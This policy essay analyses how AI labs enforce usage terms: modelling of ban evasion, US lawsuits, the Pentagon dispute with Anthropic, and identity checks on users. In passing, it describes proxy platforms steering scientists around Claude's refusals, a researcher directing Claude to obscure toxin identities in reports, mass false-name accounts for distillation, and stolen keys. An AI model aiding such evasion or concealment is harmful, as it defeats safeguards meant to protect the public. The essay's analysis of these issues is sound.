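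Clymer and colleagues acknowledge similar problems in their own method, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It rests on six assumptions, and they say that some are false but that a lab can make all of them cautious. For example, the model assumes that attempts are independent and that safeguards don't change which requests people make or in what order. It also assumes that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work. However, a lab that makes very cautious assumptions will keep overestimating the risk and burden itself and its customers unnecessarily.

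They also warn that this kind of safety case is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests. Suppose a project needs five answers instead of 100, and the violator already has an account. At the same rates, the violator would finish in one day, before the first ban, and 97% of violators would persist that long. It wouldn't matter whether a new account took an hour or a month to get, so the lab would have to prevent the violator from getting the answers at all.

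The hypothetical lab keeps testing the model after release and allows itself a month to fix any weakness it finds. A month would be much too slow if someone could use a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards to cause a disaster within days. It was soon enough in one simulation with example numbers, where the risk took three months to exceed the limit after someone published such a jailbreak.

### Organised groups and legitimate businesses

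Clymer and colleagues' model covers novices working alone and would understate the risk from an organised group. A group can divide the work of evasion among its members. If it spent 20 days arranging a supply of 2,000 accounts, each account would take 0.01 day, or about 15 minutes. Once one member found a way past the filters, the others could use it too, so their attempts would not be independent.

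Groups may also be more persistent, especially if they pay people to do the work. Suppose groups are willing to spend a year on average, instead of 30 days. Even if each account lasts only 5 days and the work takes 70 days in total, 83% of groups would persist, compared with 10% of the novices. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request returned within days of Anthropic's bans, so its accounts were probably not very hard to replace.

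A legitimate business, by contrast, can't easily continue under another name. On 17 April 2026 the chief executive of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, complained publicly that Anthropic had suspended the company's entire organisation. Belo had more than 60 accounts, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools.

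Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Belo's access after 15 hours and that the suspension was apparently a false alarm. Anthropic's email hadn't explained which rule Belo had supposedly broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without the public complaint. If 60 employees each lost a day's work, Belo lost 60 days of labour to this one mistake, more than the 50 days that the novice who needed 5 days per account lost to all ten bans.

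A ban is so costly to an honest company that the threat of one should be a strong deterrent, as long as the company believes the lab might catch it. Suppose the letting agency saves $2,000 a month by having nobody review its rejections of rental applicants, and losing Claude would cost it $50,000. If it cared only about money, it would hire a reviewer when it thought the chance of a ban was above 4% a month. Anthropic can't see whether anyone reviews the rejections, so unless an applicant or an employee complains, the real chance is probably much lower.

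## Can the terms be enforced in court, or against a government?

If Anthropic caught the letting agency and banned it, the agency would lose access to Claude but pay nothing for the months in which nobody reviewed its rejections. To get money or a court order, Anthropic would have to sue. US law gives a lab several possible grounds for suing, but most suit cases against people who got access dishonestly better than cases against customers who misuse access they paid for.

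### Grounds for a lawsuit

| Claim | What the lab must prove | Against the letting agency | Against a proxy service with false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A valid agreement, a broken promise and, for damages, a loss | Clear breach, but little loss to the lab | Good, if the lab can find the operator |
| Unauthorised computer access | Access without permission or beyond it, and usually at least $5,000 in losses | Weak, because the lab gave it access | Better, especially after a ban |
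| Fraud | A knowing lie, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss | Weak, unless the agency lied to the lab | Good |
| Copyright infringement | Ownership of a copyright, and copying of what it protects | Weak | Weak |

The main US law on unauthorised access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, the letting agency hasn't broken the Act either. Someone who uses a stolen API key, or returns under a new name after a ban, has a much weaker defence.

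That leaves breach of contract as the main claim against an ordinary deployer. The damages would be small because the agency paid its bills, and the people it harmed were rejected tenants, who have no contract with Anthropic. A court could order the agency to stop, but Anthropic can get much the same result in minutes by closing the account.

This may be why labs had rarely gone to court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its usage terms. Developers had closed accounts instead. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had built an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips to talk to voters. Microsoft did sue a group in December 2024 over stolen credentials for its AI service, but that case was more about unauthorized access than about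 a customer breaking the terms. Anthropic got OpenCode to comply through legal demands, without a lawsuit.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and legal scholar at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. Software companies can usually enforce a licence because they own the copyright in the program, and anyone who copies it outside the licence infringes that copyright. Henderson and Lemley first argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in a model's outputs or weights.

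US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, and treated the result as the machine's work. Most labs also give customers any rights that exist in the outputs. A model's weights are billions of numbers set by an automated process, with no person choosing them individually, and copyright doesn't protect purely functional things.

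A lab could compare the weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A lab could instead argue that the weights are a compressed copy of material it owns, but this would help authors who are suing AI companies, because they make a very similar argument about their own books.

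Without copyright, a lab has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. That limit matters little for account holders, because people must accept Anthropic's terms to open a Claude account, and most US courts enforce online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them. But if a customer posts Claude's answers online, another company can train a model on them without having agreed to Anthropic's terms.

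Henderson and Lemley argue that federal copyright law may override, or "preempt", a contract even when someone did agree to it. They reason that Congress decided what copyright covers, so a company shouldn't be able to use a contract to ban copying that Congress left free. The best-known decision against this view is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court held that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only the two parties. Many courts still follow it, but Henderson and Lemley point to newer decisions favoring preemption, particularly in the Second and Sixth Circuits, so the result may depend on where a lab sues.

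They think bans on building competing models are even weaker. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it offers access only to customers who agree not to compete. They also don't expect the laws on computer access and on breaking digital locks to help labs much. They conclude that legislatures should ban harmful uses directly and that labs should put more effort into technical safeguards.

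Henderson and Lemley's argument is persuasive about distillation bans, which restrict what people do with text that the lab doesn't own, but much less so about conditions on deployers. A promise to have a clinician check medical advice, for example, doesn't involve copying, so neither the lab's lack of copyright nor preemption by copyright law should matter much. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some narrow rules on responsible use, and that a lab can refuse to serve someone.

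The distillation campaigns of 2026 also involved opening thousands of accounts under false names, which may be fraud whether or not anyone owns Claude's answers. But a US judgment could be hard to collect from a company in China.

### People who never agreed to the terms

The children using the tutoring app have no contract with Anthropic, and neither does the student in Shanghai who bought access from a proxy service. If the student breaks the usage policy, Anthropic can sue only the proxy's operator for breach of contract, and has to identify the operator first. Anthropic would find it difficult to bring a claim for unauthorised access against the student if the student thought the seller had permission, and harder still to bring one against Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using Kimi.

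Terms on downloadable models are the hardest to enforce, because the developer has no account to close. Anyone can copy the weights and repost them. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly did so with the licence changed or missing, and that one website offered the image generator Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its Llama model in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

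A government can act in such cases without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The lawsuit concerned the harm itself, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, but it works only against illegal uses.

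### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), which wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

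Anthropic had written a looser usage policy for this work. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't access the scores.

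In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, as an essential supplier, to provide Claude without the limits.

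Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some were given six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

Refusing therefore put much more than the $200 million agreement at risk. Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

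### Two courts and two designations

The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Both suits challenged the punishment Anthropic received for insisting on a usage policy, and neither tried to make the department obey that policy.

The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a risk, since the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still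 negotiating contract language with Amodei and emailed him that "we are very close here".

The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under it (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the two judges in the majority held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it denies its user some function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever.

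The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California court concluded that the government wanted to punish a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. The government's motive could decide the dispute, because a company's right to criticise the government is much better protected than its right to a government contract on its own terms.

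On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the request would be granted, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 law stands for now.

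### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract still allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

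| | Anthropic's policy for the department | OpenAI's published contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| What the lab can check | No access to prompts or risk scores | OpenAI runs its own classifiers, and its security-cleared staff are involved |

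The weapons clause adds little to existing rules, because it applies only where the law or the department's own policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes to them wouldn't loosen it. But in the published extracts, only the directive on autonomous weapons is cited in a specific dated version.

OpenAI added the surveillance clause on 2 March, after what The Intercept (2026) described as widespread criticism of the agreement's vagueness. The clause also covers personal data that the government buys from companies, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The restriction is real but covers only intentional surveillance, whereas one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user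 intended.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the dispute, records speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, or even ineffective, because Hegseth had refused to give Anthropic the same guarantees. OpenAI disagrees, saying that other labs reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI serves its models only from the cloud and can check that the department is respecting the red lines. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement doesn't cover.

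OpenAI has the stronger argument about detecting violations. Anthropic's ban was stricter, but Anthropic had no way of knowing whether the department was obeying it. Still, OpenAI's classifiers, like any others, will struggle to tell a permitted search from a forbidden one when the two look alike. If OpenAI does find a violation, the remedy it describes is to end the contract.

### Who should set the limits

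The department argues that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can hold to account. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. AFPI, a conservative policy institute that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but shouldn't become embedded in military systems and still keep a veto over lawful operations. The objection is partly practical, because a commander can't easily replace a supplier in the middle of an operation.

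Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

These two arguments aren't equally strong. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about when its product fails, so Anthropic was well placed to judge whether Claude was fit to control weapons. It has no comparable authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, which is ordinarily a question for Congress. But Congress has not settled that question for AI, and a company doesn't need special authority to decline work it thinks is wrong. The California court said nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier, and switching would have answered most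 of AFPI's objection.

The department was asking only for lawful uses, so Anthropic could not have asked a regulator or the police to stop them. Claude's refusals offered some protection. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But a lab that adapts a model for military work removes many such refusals on purpose. The contract may then be the main barrier, and it restrains a powerful customer only if the lab would rather lose that customer than give way.

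The lab also needs some way to learn what the customer is doing, and Anthropic could only ask. Media reports in the court record say that it raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the department still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

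More technical control would let a lab check for itself whether its terms are being followed, but it might increase the legal risk. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned that Anthropic could change how Claude behaves by training new versions. OpenAI can update the classifiers on a system the department is already using, which is a more direct way to deny the department a function. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a future secretary who fell out with OpenAI could use that control as grounds for designating OpenAI too.

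## Would know-your-customer checks close the gap?

Unlike the Department of War, proxy services and their customers hide who they are. One remedy is for labs to verify people's identities before selling them access, as banks must do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. These checks would help most against evaders who need many accounts, and in deciding who should get a model with looser filters. They would do little about a business that gives its real name and then ignores the usage policy.

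### What banks do

Checking a passport is only part of KYC. Suppose someone opens a bank account for a new café.

1. The bank identifies the customer by asking for the company's name and address and the names of its owners.
2. It verifies the answers against identity documents and official registers.
3. It assesses the risk. A café takes a lot of cash, which makes it useful for laundering money, so the bank may ask more questions than it would ask a dentist.
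4. It monitors the account. If a café that usually takes $10,000 a week sends $200,000 abroad, the bank should investigate and may have to tell the government.

A lab could take the same steps with a deployer, but the last two would be harder. A bank can see how much money moves and where it goes, which is much of what it needs to spot laundering, while a lab sees only requests and answers. It could verify that a clinic exists and still not know whether a doctor reviews the advice.

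US banks were slow to comply with rules of this kind. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums between accounts or days, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

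Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the US rules. Although the figures are from different years, the US total is roughly $180 of private spending for every dollar in FinCEN's budget.

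Those costs include more than KYC, and they don't measure how much crime KYC prevents. More reports don't necessarily mean less laundering, because a bank that fears a penalty may report customers it has little reason to suspect.

### Checks on buyers of computing power

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft instead of building their own data centres. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these companies to run know-your-customer checks on their largest AI customers, to find out who was training powerful models, not who was using them.

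The checks would apply above a certain total number of calculations. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a threshold that would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The cloud company would verify the identities of the customer and the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also ask what the computing power was for, look into anyone the customer sublet it to, and report high-risk customers to the government.

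Customers could evade such a threshold by splitting their purchases, much as bank customers evaded the $10,000 rule. Suppose the threshold were 100,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for 100 days. A customer that bought 20,000 chip-days from each of six cloud companies would exceed it, but each company would see only a fifth of the threshold. The companies could catch this by comparing records, though Egan and Heim warned that US competition law might restrict such comparisons. The government would also have to review the threshold regularly, because better training methods can produce the same capability with less computing power.

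In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. Its export control agency, BIS, said the rule would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that providers would have to track every customer's identity, verify the foreign ones, and make sure that foreign resellers ran their own programmes. They would also have to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for hacking. Anthropic's commercial terms put no such duty on deployers.

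The proposal would have been a heavy burden for some companies. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits, government approval of identification programmes, and significant civil and criminal penalties. Amazon could probably bear this burden more easily than a small web host. The trade group i2Coalition told the Commerce Department in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses.

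Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

The government has since relied more on export licences for chips. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made know-your-customer checks a condition of some licences for exports to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

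A wider rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was designed to stop companies getting round restrictions by using American chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China, and companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

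"Significant" means above a set level of combined chip performance. Linked data centres count as one, so spreading a customer's work across them doesn't avoid the rule. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that the government had already decided not to enforce. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the new rule.

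Under the November rule, suppliers and data centres will have to learn who ultimately owns their customers, though the rule doesn't prescribe an identity check. It could make distillation less useful to a Chinese lab, which needs chips to train a model on the answers it has collected. But it won't help Anthropic find out who is behind an account, because a hacker can send requests to Claude without renting any chips.

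### Checks on buyers of model access

Labs have begun to run their own checks on users. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would verify users' identities with government-issued documents, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. These checks can't have covered every developer, because PIRG's testers later got access to OpenAI's API by giving only basic details.

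OpenAI requires extra checks for people who want fewer refusals for security work. Individuals must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. OpenAI now offers this access in two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red, which is for approved organisations, reduces refusals on the newest models and can include specialised hacking models. OpenAI considers applicants' intended use as well as their identity, and signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

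Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. It may ask when someone wants certain capabilities, as a routine check, or when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and stores the images.

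Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* goes much further. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include versions of Mythos:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Evidence beyond identity | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | A description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
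| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Proof such as accreditation, certificates or past test reports | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test such systems | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Customers in every tier must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations with an existing exemption need not allow this for internal work. The programme therefore has all four parts of bank KYC, while a passport check alone has only the first two.

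Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose work is hindered by its biology filters. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes both programmes as routes to Mythos 5.1.

Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose a KYC scheme for AI tools that design proteins and predict their structure. They argue that filters alone work poorly in this field, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. Their scheme has three tiers:

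- Research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.
- Software compares the tool's outputs with known biological sequences and estimates what they might do.
- Monitoring looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the research a user has declared.

They say that institutions and the companies hosting these tools could start immediately, without a new law.

Anthropic's biology cases raise a problem for the first tier. The researcher who planned the bird flu experiments worked in what Anthropic called "a credible institutional context", and both researchers who redesigned venoms or toxins worked for state-backed programmes. Their institutions might well have vouched for them. Someone would have to decide which institutions to trust, and governments would probably disagree.

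Monitoring might have worked better. The researcher who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The researcher may have had an innocent reason, such as commercial secrecy, but someone monitoring the work would have had good reason to ask.

Scientists can also be honest without knowing what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have passed an identity check and truthfully described their own research.

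### Five routes to a model

| Route | What an identity check establishes | What the lab still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A subscription behind another product | A real adult holds the account | That the product exists, and who uses it |
| A shared account | The identity of one user | Who the other users are |
| A proxy service | Who registered each account, if the identity is genuine | Who is sending the requests |
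| A stolen API key | Who owns the key | Who stole it |
| A verified deployer | Which business is responsible | Who its end users are, and whether it follows the policy |

Identity checks should help most against proxy services, because they need so many accounts. If a lab allowed each verified person only one account, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people. If the operator had to pay each of them $50 to lend their name, it would cost $1 million, which many small resellers couldn't afford.

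A large AI company could afford to get around the checks with borrowed identities. If Alibaba had needed 10,000 of them at $50 each to collect its 151 million exchanges, they would have cost $500,000, or about a third of a cent per exchange.

Checks could also make a ban last longer, because a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address. For this to work, the lab or its contractor would have to compare each new customer with the people it has already banned. Anthropic doesn't say whether Persona does this.

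A company can be properly registered and still conceal who controls it, as MiniMax did when it set up a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic doesn't include owners in the details it tells organisations to prepare. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, cloud companies would verify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. A similar requirement for AI accounts would help Anthropic enforce its ban on subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

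The founder of the tutoring company would pass an identity check, and the check wouldn't reveal the children using the account. Anthropic would have to notice that the pattern of use doesn't look like one person's, then ask about it. The two flatmates who share a subscription could also pass, because only one of them would need to show identification. Anthropic could require a selfie at every login, but that would be very intrusive when the sharing saves the flatmates only $20 a month.

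Verification could make stolen keys more dangerous, since a key from a vetted security firm may come with looser filters. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore added rules about logins. Organisations with Anthropic's Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. Customers in the two higher tiers must already turn API keys off. OpenAI accepts API requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses.

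Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had access through a stolen key for three weeks. Replacing keys weekly would have ended that access at least two weeks sooner, unless they could also steal the replacements.

### Making deployers know their customers

Checking the direct customer is enough only if that customer is also the user. Both labs have so far dealt with this by restricting who can build products on their least filtered models. OpenAI doesn't let customers use Daybreak in products for outsiders, and directs companies that want this to a separate partner programme. It also bans reselling or proxying access.

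By default, Anthropic's cyber programme covers only a customer's internal work. A security firm can apply for permission to serve clients if its own staff operate Claude and review everything the clients receive. Anthropic also considers applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts.

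Customers of another company's platform built on Claude can seek this access themselves by linking their platform account to Anthropic and applying for verification. Anthropic then knows who the end user is without trusting the platform's word. This seems sensible for a few thousand security professionals, but few people would send their passport to Anthropic to ask an insurer's chatbot about a claim.

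For ordinary products, a lab could instead make deployers identify their own users and keep the records. Safety identifiers already let OpenAI block one user of a study app, but that student can return with a new email address. The app could recognise the student if it had verified their identity, but an app with 10,000 students would have to check all of them to keep one from coming back. It would be more proportionate to verify only users who want a restricted capability or whom the lab has flagged.

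A know-your-customer duty would work best with honest deployers. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request already knew that its customers were life scientists, and used this knowledge to help them avoid Claude's refusals. The duty would have changed nothing unless someone could punish the operator for hiding its customers. Banks' behaviour before 1985 suggests that even legitimate businesses may neglect such a duty if nobody enforces it.

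More know-your-customer checks also wouldn't protect the letting agency's applicants from its unreviewed decisions, because the agency already knows their names, incomes and previous addresses.

### Objections and replies

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that some people treat a chatbot as a therapist or close friend. Linking those conversations to a verified name could badly expose these users if the data leaked or a court demanded it. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about Anthropic storing their data and using it for other purposes.

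Anthropic says it doesn't train models on identity data or copy the images onto its own systems. It can still view the images through Persona when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. The limits are reasonable, but users can't easily check that Anthropic and Persona keep to them.

BlueDot Impact replies that someone using a chatbot for therapy is unlikely to need a model's dangerous capabilities. If labs checked only people who wanted those capabilities, most private conversations would not be linked to a passport. Anthropic's checks are broader, because signs of resale or an unsupported location can also trigger them. An honest customer who travels to an unsupported country could have to show identification to keep using Claude.

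Some people can't pass the checks. Anthropic accepts documents from most but not all countries. It rejects photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement passport might have nothing suitable. Applicants also need a phone with a camera. People can try again, use a different document or contact Anthropic, but the company doesn't promise them another way to prove who they are.

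The number of honest people excluded and the cost of the checks both depend on how many people the lab has to verify. In the earlier example, the lab has 9.95 million honest accounts. If 2% of those customers lacked a suitable document, a universal check would exclude 199,000 honest people. If the lab checked only 100,000 honest applicants for its riskiest capabilities, it would exclude 2,000, and they could still use its ordinary models. At $2 per check, the cost would fall from $19.9 million to $200,000.

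OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) takes a graduated approach, arguing that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A full review still takes more work than a passport check. Anthropic says decisions on Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

The evidence required for higher tiers may also favour established companies. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential needs to have been registered for at least a year and to employ at least two testers with security certificates. A capable new firm may meet neither requirement. Its staff could apply for Defense Access, but that doesn't cover the authorised attacks such firms carry out for clients.

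Another objection is that criminals will use borrowed or stolen identities. A Russian espionage group that used Claude stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, so a name and identity number are weak proof of who is registering. Asking for the physical document and a live selfie makes stolen records harder to use, but it doesn't help when someone agrees to register an account for another person.

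A genuine professional record doesn't prove good intentions either. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for such rewards, can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic therefore needs to keep monitoring people after it approves them, and it can withdraw access at any time.

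Strict checks may also push people towards models without them, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. Fable's safeguards had a similar effect on Zhipu. This objection is weaker when the alternative is much less capable, as it was for the bird flu researcher.

Labs also differ in how widely they open access. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its cyber scheme, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Wider access helps more defenders, but it leaves less time to examine each applicant. By October, Anthropic had opened Defense Access to individuals too and aimed to decide on applications within two days.

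BlueDot Impact suggests that labs could use know-your-customer checks while society adapts to a new capability, then release the model more widely once the capability is no longer dangerous. For cyberattacks, this might mean giving verified defenders time to find and fix flaws before everyone else can search for them. If an open-weight model reached the same level before they finished, attackers could use that instead, and the defenders' head start would end.
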